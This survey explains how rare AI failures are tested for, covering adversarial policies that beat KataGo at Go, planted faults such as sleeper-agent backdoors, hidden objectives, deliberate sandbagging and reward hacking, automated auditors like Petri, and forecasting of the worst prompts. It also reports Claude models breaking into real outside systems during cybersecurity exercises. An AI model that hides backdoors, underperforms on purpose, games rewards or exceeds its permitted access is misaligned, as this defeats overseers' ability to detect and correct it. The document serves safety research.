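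Dietrich and colleagues' second example, a drone that must stay within a range of heights, shows the same gain. With a million tests and a one-in-a-million chance of error, their method gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing. The true rate was about 1.37%. The shape they drew missed some of the failures, so they targeted only 15% of the tests and drew the rest from the operating distribution. But a million random tests would find more than 13,000 failures, and neither example tests the method on a system that fails as rarely as Uesato's humanoid.

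As DNV notes, the guarantee still depends on a realistic simulator and the right operating distribution.

For a four-legged robot, He and colleagues used one learned score to choose difficult terrain for the tests, to choose terrain for retraining, and to decide when a specialist controller should take over from the ordinary one as the robot walked. They estimated that the original robot failed in 3.6 runs in 10,000 and the retrained one in 1.5. If the score underrates the difficulty of some kind of terrain, the robot gets little practice on it, may not switch controllers there, and seldom meets it in the tests. The researchers mix in some uniformly chosen terrain so that every type can appear, but this does not make the underrated types common.

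They also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. Over 50 trials, the weighted failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7% after retraining. Because the weights were so uneven, the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², was only 12.4. The 95% interval for the retrained arm is 1.3% to 6.6%, but the researchers calculated it by resampling the same 50 trials, so it doesn't account for any type of failure that never occurred in them.

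## Superhuman Go programs: a weakness that ordinary play did not reveal

Uesato and colleagues knew where to look for failures because weaker versions of their agents had already failed often. Researchers had no such clues for the best programs for the board game Go, which were far stronger than any human and had shown no serious weakness in years of public use. In 2022, researchers found a serious weakness by training an opponent to expose one.

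In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it.

### How KataGo learned

KataGo is an open-source Go program with a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, it uses the network to explore possible continuations. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored, and more visits make the program stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the best KataGo network of mid-2022 played like a weak professional without search and surpassed every human when it used more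 than 128 visits a move.

KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Training adjusted the network to predict each game's winner and the moves its search had favoured. There was good reason to expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because a copy that found an easy trick would win with it, and the network would then learn to avoid it. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

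Both sides of a self-play game use the same network, so they make the same mistakes. If the network misjudges some type of position, neither side has a reason to aim for it, and training produces few examples to learn from. Games against strong humans are similarly selective, because strong players look for good moves and seldom reach positions that only bad moves lead to. KataGo's record was therefore excellent evidence about games between players who are trying to play well, but weak evidence about other kinds of games.

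### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, with the sole goal of beating a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has this level of access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so it first played early versions of KataGo. It moved on to a later version each time it won more than half its games, then played the final version at increasing levels of search. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attack that worked on a very early version did not work well on later ones, so testers could not have assumed that a weakness found in a weak version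 would carry over.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

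Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired version and found a much deeper weakness, which was also present in the original version without the passing rule. With KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, far above the human level, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. They estimated that training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of what KataGo's training had used.

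The passing rule introduced a new fault. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. The repaired KataGo could not pass, and another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and win. That adversary lost to the unrepaired program.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it usually plays elsewhere because its network rates the ring as safe. The network often gives KataGo a better than 99% chance of winning until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

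The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. A rating system that gives each player a single number for strength cannot represent this cycle, so a high rating does not rule out losses to weak players.

A Go program can lose without being at fault, because its opponent may be the stronger player. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a standard called human robustness. A system fails this standard if, at some point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over without hindsight and would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring almost every time.

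Other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A player of its standard should have won none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several more programs.

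### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness. For each, they trained new adversaries against the defended program.

As a first defence, KataGo's developers had already begun in December 2022 to start 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions that contained rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Even with no search, the network won 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

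The second defence automated this contest. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries used in its training. But the ninth adversary, trained after the program was finished, won most of its games against it at 4,096 visits.

For the third, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo and the other programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to detect a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans, but a retrained adversary also beat it with rings. They concluded that convolutional networks were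 not the cause and that self-play was a likely remaining explanation.

| Program attacked | New adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
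| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Not reported | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The 10% in the first row is a later estimate of a figure that Wang and colleagues had put at 14%. The percentages include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from, so they overstate the compute needed to defeat a repaired program once an attack exists. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of training beyond its starting point, or 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train the network. The 467% is high mainly because the transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training. Adapting the old adversary to it took about 409 GPU-days.

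The defences did make attacks harder. No new adversary matched the original 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and some won only when the program searched little. An adversary trained from an early starting point against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also weakened the program's ordinary play, as the undefended 2022 network beat it in 66% of games at equal search.

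One adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo would normally recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented this, and a group that had seemed dead survived. To encourage variety, the researchers had started this adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack.

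### Newer networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more hopeful result for networks that combine convolutional and transformer layers. They trained one such network and one purely convolutional network on a million human games. Each then played the original adversary 720 times, from 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24% of its games.

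The mixed network handles those rings better, but the adversary had learned to beat KataGo, and nobody retrained it against the mixed network. The May 2023 version of KataGo had looked even safer against the same adversary until further training of the adversary raised its win rate to 47%.

In August 2026, after these attacks, the KataGo project began moving its self-play to transformer networks, which it describes as stronger and more efficient. On its training site, the project rates networks using more than two million games, all between KataGo networks, and warns that this may slightly inflate the ratings. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a newly trained adversary, so it is unknown whether they still have the weakness.

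### Retesting a repaired system

A program that has learned to handle one attack and a program that no longer has the underlying weakness will both pass a test that repeats the attack. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore close to 1, and passing is hardly any evidence of a general repair. A collection of known attacks is a selective sample, and it becomes more selective when developers train on it. To learn whether the repair generalises, testers need to search again for attacks on the repaired system. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for malicious instructions hidden in text that language-model agents read, reruns its search against whatever defence is in place.

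A fresh search can also fail because of a flaw in the search itself. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the programs they were meant to beat, which made those programs look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all of those programs, even when the programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Several searches from different starting points are therefore better evidence than one, although they may all miss the same weakness.

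Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring a program's robustness by the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against it with no more search than the program uses. The computing used to train any successful adversary is an upper limit on this amount, but failed attempts don't establish a lower limit because a better method might succeed with less. For a 50% win rate, the amount can't exceed the computing needed to train the program itself, since a copy would win half the games.

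It is still unclear whether developers can eventually defend Go programs against these attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computing than finding it; over their nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, if someone can find varied attacks with less computing. So far, new attacks have kept coming from the same broad family, and training on some rings has not taught the programs to handle the rest.

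### When the adversary's win rate matters

The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo does not show how often KataGo fails in ordinary use, because the adversary steered every game towards the weakness. Testers cannot correct for this, since nobody has measured how often ordinary play reaches positions that expose the weakness.

The reply is largely right for someone who uses KataGo to analyse their own games. The ring weakness will rarely affect the analysis, and the nine-round defence would not be worth using because it made the program weaker in normal positions. KataGo's developers kept the share of ring positions in training small for a similar reason.

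A low failure rate in ordinary use is much less reassuring when other people choose the inputs and can gain from a failure. Suppose the ring attack succeeds 90% of the time. If one opponent in 10,000 uses it, KataGo loses 9 games in 100,000 to it. If one in ten does, it loses 9 in 100. The program is the same in both cases, and the share of opponents who use the attack can change quickly once somebody publishes it. KataGo's years of clean public use were a poor guide to its results on public servers after people learned the method.

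## Language models with a planted fault: which tests find it

When a search finds nothing, as happened with some searches against the repaired Go programs, the system may be sound or the search may have been weak. To reduce this uncertainty, language model researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to testers who don't know what the fault is, and count how often each method finds it.

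The share of planted faults that a method finds is its sensitivity, and the share it misses is its miss rate. Passes on an ordinary model reveal neither, because nobody knows how many faults that model has. If the researchers also include sound models, they can measure false alarms. A clean result then multiplies the odds that a model is faulty by

miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

Kaur illustrated this likelihood ratio with invented numbers, but planted faults let researchers measure its two parts.

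### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an influential early experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2024 was the trigger, the hidden condition that sets off the fault. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would see only secure code.

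The researchers then tried to remove the fault with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behaviour could survive training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safe in evaluations but still had the fault.

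Hubinger and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could see that the fault remained after safety training. Their experiment did not measure how often testers who didn't know the trigger would find the fault.

### A hidden aim and four teams

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave the model 52 false beliefs about what raises these scores, such as including chocolate in a recipe even where it makes no sense. They also trained the model not to reveal its aim.

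Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams succeeded and the fourth did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Anthropic later published a replication of the model and reported that it also withstands attacks by testers who can only send prompts.

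Four teams and one fault are too few to estimate a detection rate, and no team could repeat the exercise once it knew the answer. Language models can repeat it because they start each run with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a model with similar tools found the planted aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, as models playing Wason's game do. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the model with this planted fault while developing the investigator.

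Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent wasn't told which behaviour to look for and held hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

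### How an automated auditor works

Anthropic introduced Petri, the best-documented tool of this kind, in *Petri* (2025) and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. In one example, an AI adviser at a wealth management firm finds a file showing that tomorrow's update will make it favour risky investments for every client. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the files, tools and tool results that the target model sees. The auditor adapts to the target's answers, and if the target refuses, it can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores each transcript on up to 36 default scales, such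 as deception of the user. The researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts, revises the seeds and runs the audit again.

A fixed prompt set takes less computing to run and puts the same questions to every model, so its results are easy to compare. But it covers only what its writers thought of. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole categories of realistic requests instead, partly because fixed sets tend to miss rare failures. An auditor model can follow up an odd answer over many turns, and it saves researchers from building each simulated workplace by hand, but it uses more computing. In Petri's first trial, five auditor models each ran 111 seeds against every target, and five judges scored all 555 conversations per target, for a total of 2,775 scores each.

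The variety of scenarios depends heavily on the seeds. Anthropic found that models were good at producing variants of a seed but not particularly good at inventing scenarios from scratch. Sheshadri and colleagues describe Petri's original seeds as fairly narrow, with many opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Conversations that start from the same seed are also unlikely to be independent tests, just like prompts from a shared template.

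An average Petri score depends on the mix of seeds, so it is not a failure rate. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models. Bloom, a related tool, measures how often and how severely one named behaviour appears across generated scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report that it reliably separates ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. But its frequencies describe the generated scenarios, which need not match the operating distribution.

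### Detection rates on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing methods on many faults. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, by training models either on documents that describe the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models.

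The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on each target.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
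| Chat, and raw text for the target to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, and messages the target writes as if it were the user, prompted in bulk | 53.2% |
| Chat, and forced openings for the target's answers, written in bulk | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a change to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

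The first three tools added almost nothing when the investigator had to write its own inputs. The investigator often ignored the tools or used them badly. The gain came from having a helper model generate many varied inputs at once.

The training method mattered as much as the tool. The investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs across tools on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and the best tool in the table found 86.6% of faults in these models. The average was 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool beat plain chat on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

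Suppose an investigator has a 35.5% detection rate and never accuses a sound model. If the probability of a fault was 50% before the audit, a clean result would lower it only to 39%. With a 58% detection rate, the probability would fall to 30%. Both figures are optimistic, because AuditBench contained no sound models and the investigator knew there was a fault to find.

Repeating a weak audit helps less than the average rate implies, because the average mixes easy faults with hard ones. With chat alone, the investigator found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it found the fault in only 1 of 16. If every fault had the average 35.5% chance of discovery, ten runs would all miss it about 1% of the time. With a 1-in-16 chance, they would all miss it 52% of the time. Switching tools helped far more than repetition would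 have, since bulk text completion found this fault in 15 of 16 runs. Each tool's average rate comes from 896 runs but only 14 behaviours, so it predicts the rate for a new behaviour less reliably than the number of runs suggests.

Some planted faults also appear rarely in answers to everyday requests. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave 14 of the AuditBench models such requests and counted how many answers showed the fault. The share ranged from over 80% for flattery to about 0.01% for giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. A tester using random everyday requests would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once. Yet the AuditBench investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs with the tool that makes the target write the user's messages. The target wrote messages from users who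 claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this.

A tool can have a low detection rate because it is badly built or because its output is poorly used. On a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, sparse autoencoders pointed to features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. The honesty tool did worst in the original benchmark. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a redesigned version found 83% to 91% of the faults in the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original version.

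Success rates also depend on the scoring rule. Allowing ten guesses is lenient. *Distill to Detect* (2026) counts a success only if the final report names the exact hidden preference, such as one for owls, although its auditors know they are looking for a preference. The rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

### False alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability. The other three were sound but had harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were underperforming deliberately.

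The team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two underperforming models but also all three sound ones, so being flagged was no evidence of a fault. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts had made harmless oddities look suspicious. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full ability of both underperforming models, and the team identified the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved sound models too, and the team finished with two of the five classified correctly.

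Anthropic did better in an easier exercise, which Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, but not to hide it from auditors, and added two versions with no planted fault. Petri ran about 700 seeds and produced about 2,100 transcripts, as in a real pre-release audit. A researcher then had two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly.

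The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but those few cases were hard to see in averages that also included many milder problems, which the sound models had too. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. For rare failures, the worst results can therefore be much more informative than the mean. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated scores would have been enough if the sound models had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5.

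All three saboteurs were caught and both sound models were cleared, but these samples are small. By the zero-failure bound, the miss rate could be as high as 63%, even for saboteurs this obvious, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

### How the auditor's briefing changes the result

An automated auditor's sensitivity can also change when the target model stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. They scored reward hacking from 1 to 10 and ran about 20 conversations for each combination of auditor, target and briefing.

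Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration, which other researchers had recommended for realism, cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum either way. Giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise came from the benchmark's abstract, which the researchers had included with the records and which may have shown the auditor what sort of trap to set.

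Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. A developer who saw only the score of 1.3 might conclude that the model seldom cheats, even though the same model scored 4.8 with a plainer briefing. Developers can check a briefing by trying it on a model with a planted fault. If the briefing makes an auditor miss the known fault, it is probably a bad one to use on an unknown model.

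### Tests that train the model further

Sometimes none of the prompts that testers try reveals the fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted five faults that appear only when the model's instructions imply that nobody reviews its answers. They paired each faulty model with a sound one and tried ten known prompt attacks on every model, collecting 100 answers per attack. The faulty and sound models gave incriminating answers at indistinguishable rates, so the likelihood ratio for these attacks was close to 1.

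Kane and colleagues then trained a small, randomly chosen share of each model's parameters on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five faulty models showed the behaviour more strongly than their sound partners. The tester can run this test without knowing the trigger, but must suspect the right behaviour and have examples of it, so this is another positive test. Kane and colleagues have not established its miss rate or false-alarm rate.

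Prasanna and colleagues trained a second model, the student, to imitate the suspect model's answers to everyday requests. They hoped the student would learn the fault more readily than it learned to hide it. Under direct questioning, the original models confessed in 22% of answers on average, and the students in 65% at the point in training when they confessed most often. The gain was much smaller for models with the stronger training against confession. To check for false alarms, the researchers also trained a student on answers from a model with no planted fault. This student confessed to 12 of the 14 faults at most 1.5% of the time, but to the other two 16.5% of the time, so a confession to either of those two is weaker evidence.

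### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these rates are for faults that researchers planted, and natural faults might be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The success of text completion on document-trained models seems partly an artefact of planting, since the tool elicits the same sort of text that the models were trained on. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Prasanna and colleagues say that no planted model yet reliably evades audits through strategy, for example by recognising that it is being tested, as a more capable model might.

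Natural faults could also be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues' models underperformed because a team had trained them to fool auditors, and they did so without any visible reasoning. A model that deliberately underperformed without such training might reveal the plan in its written reasoning. Many natural faults also occur in models that were never trained to conceal them.

Some models may barely show the fault planted in them. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench and kept the seven that clearly showed their stated behaviour. If an auditor misses the fault in one of the other six, the cause may be poor planting rather than a flaw in the audit.

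There are few direct comparisons. Kane and colleagues tried their training test on two natural faults. One was the tendency of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B to claim that it has run code when it can't. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) had found that fault with the automated search behind *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of more than 1,300 unexpected behaviour patterns. For this fault, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found in Qwen. The test therefore also worked on this natural fault, though Kane and colleagues already knew the fault was there.

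Detection rates for planted faults range from about 22% to 87%, depending on the training and the tool, so no single correction could convert them into rates for natural faults. They are more useful for rejecting tests, because an audit that misses simple, overt planted faults probably can't be trusted to find subtle natural ones. Even an audit that catches the planted faults may miss natural ones.

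Anthropic's own audits failed in this way. In 2026 the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Running more conversations from the old scenarios would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

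## Forecasting the worst prompt: from a thousand test queries to deployment

An audit may produce a few thousand conversations, but widely used language models answer billions of prompts a day, and some of those may be more dangerous than any the audit tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, February 2025), by researchers mostly at Anthropic, presents a way to estimate how dangerous such prompts would be without finding one. The method measures how close a model comes to failing on each test prompt, then extrapolates from the prompts that came closest.

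### More than a pass or a fail

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be anything from 0 to 1, but a single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred. Suppose two models each give one safe answer to each of 1,000 prompts. The first model's worst prompt would draw a harmful answer once in 100 tries, and the second model's once in a billion. Their test results are identical, but the first model is much closer to failing, and a larger set of prompts will probably include some with even higher elicitation probabilities.

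The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the operating distribution. Jones and colleagues are more interested in the tail, the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and define three risks for a deployment of n prompts.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. It matters most when someone who finds a dangerous prompt can reuse it or pass it on.

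The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, so it includes only prompts that routinely produce the behaviour.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk, meaning the probability that at least one prompt elicits the behavior, can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk would be 63%.

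### Extending the line

To forecast these risks, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. Converting a score back gives p = e^(−e^(−ψ)), which is always between 0 and 1, so extending a trend in the scores always gives a valid probability.

The shape of the trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel. If S(x) is the share of cases above x, a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has

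S(x) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β).

Far out in the tail, ε is small and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β,

which is a straight line. The scores themselves don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution. If their maximum does, their tail has the same straight-line form, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The tester takes the ten highest scores from m test prompts and treats the highest as the level that a share 1/(m + 1) of all prompts reach, the next as the level that 2/(m + 1) reach, and so on. Ordinary least squares then gives a and b. To forecast the score Q(n) that one prompt in n exceeds, set S = 1/n:

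−log n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a.

(The last step printed in the paper has log n − b, which does not follow from the line.)

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has one of at least 0.01. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58.

| Share of prompts at this level or above | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
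|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, measured | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000, measured | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000, forecast | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000, forecast | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |

Let p be the worst prompt's probability of failure. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by 1.5, so −log p follows a power law. If the worst of 1,000 test prompts had a 1% chance of failure, a developer would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about one time in eight.

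The same line gives the other two risks. It reaches a probability of 0.5 at about one prompt in 47 million, so that is the forecast behaviour frequency for a threshold of 0.5. To forecast the aggregate risk, the tester draws n elicitation probabilities at random, taking ordinary ones from the test results and rarer ones from the line, and combines them with the formula above.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy. Language models' average error on new text falls as a power law with longer training, and taking the worst of a larger set of prompts resembles searching longer for a bad one. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the evidence for the method has to come from how accurately it forecasts.

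### Nineteen dangerous substances

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The prompts were meant to draw out the answer without containing it, and the researchers discarded any that included the key term. They measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

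Measuring tiny probabilities by sampling answers would have taken too much computation, so in most of the experiments the researchers chose one sentence that answers the question and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes one pass through the model, because a language model gives a probability for every possible next word. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of the key term alone, given the words before it, which is higher than the probability of the whole sentence.

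They divided the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used a test set to forecast the worst prompt in each deployment set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sizes.

For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model, which amounts to drawing a bell curve through all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous error because they reassure developers falsely. The log-normal model underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of cases and the ten-score line in 34%. The line was also closer on average:

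| Forecast for dangerous substances | Average error, ten-score line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The log-normal model does badly because its fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. More testing hardly helped it, whereas the fitted line's average error for worst-query risk fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000.

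An error by a factor of 47 rarely matters here, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny, and it makes no practical difference whether it is one in 10²⁰ or one in 10²². Because these results mostly concern such tiny probabilities, they are only weak evidence about probabilities of 1% or more, which matter much more to developers.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 answers, and in some cases 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key term anywhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. When a deployment prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but no test prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. To use the forecast as a warning, a developer would also need to know how often the forecast exceeds 0.5 when no deployment prompt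 does.

Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 answers. Only the ten highest scores affect the fitted line, so Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early on prompts that clearly won't score in the top ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that better estimates of a single prompt's small probability of failure could also improve the forecast.

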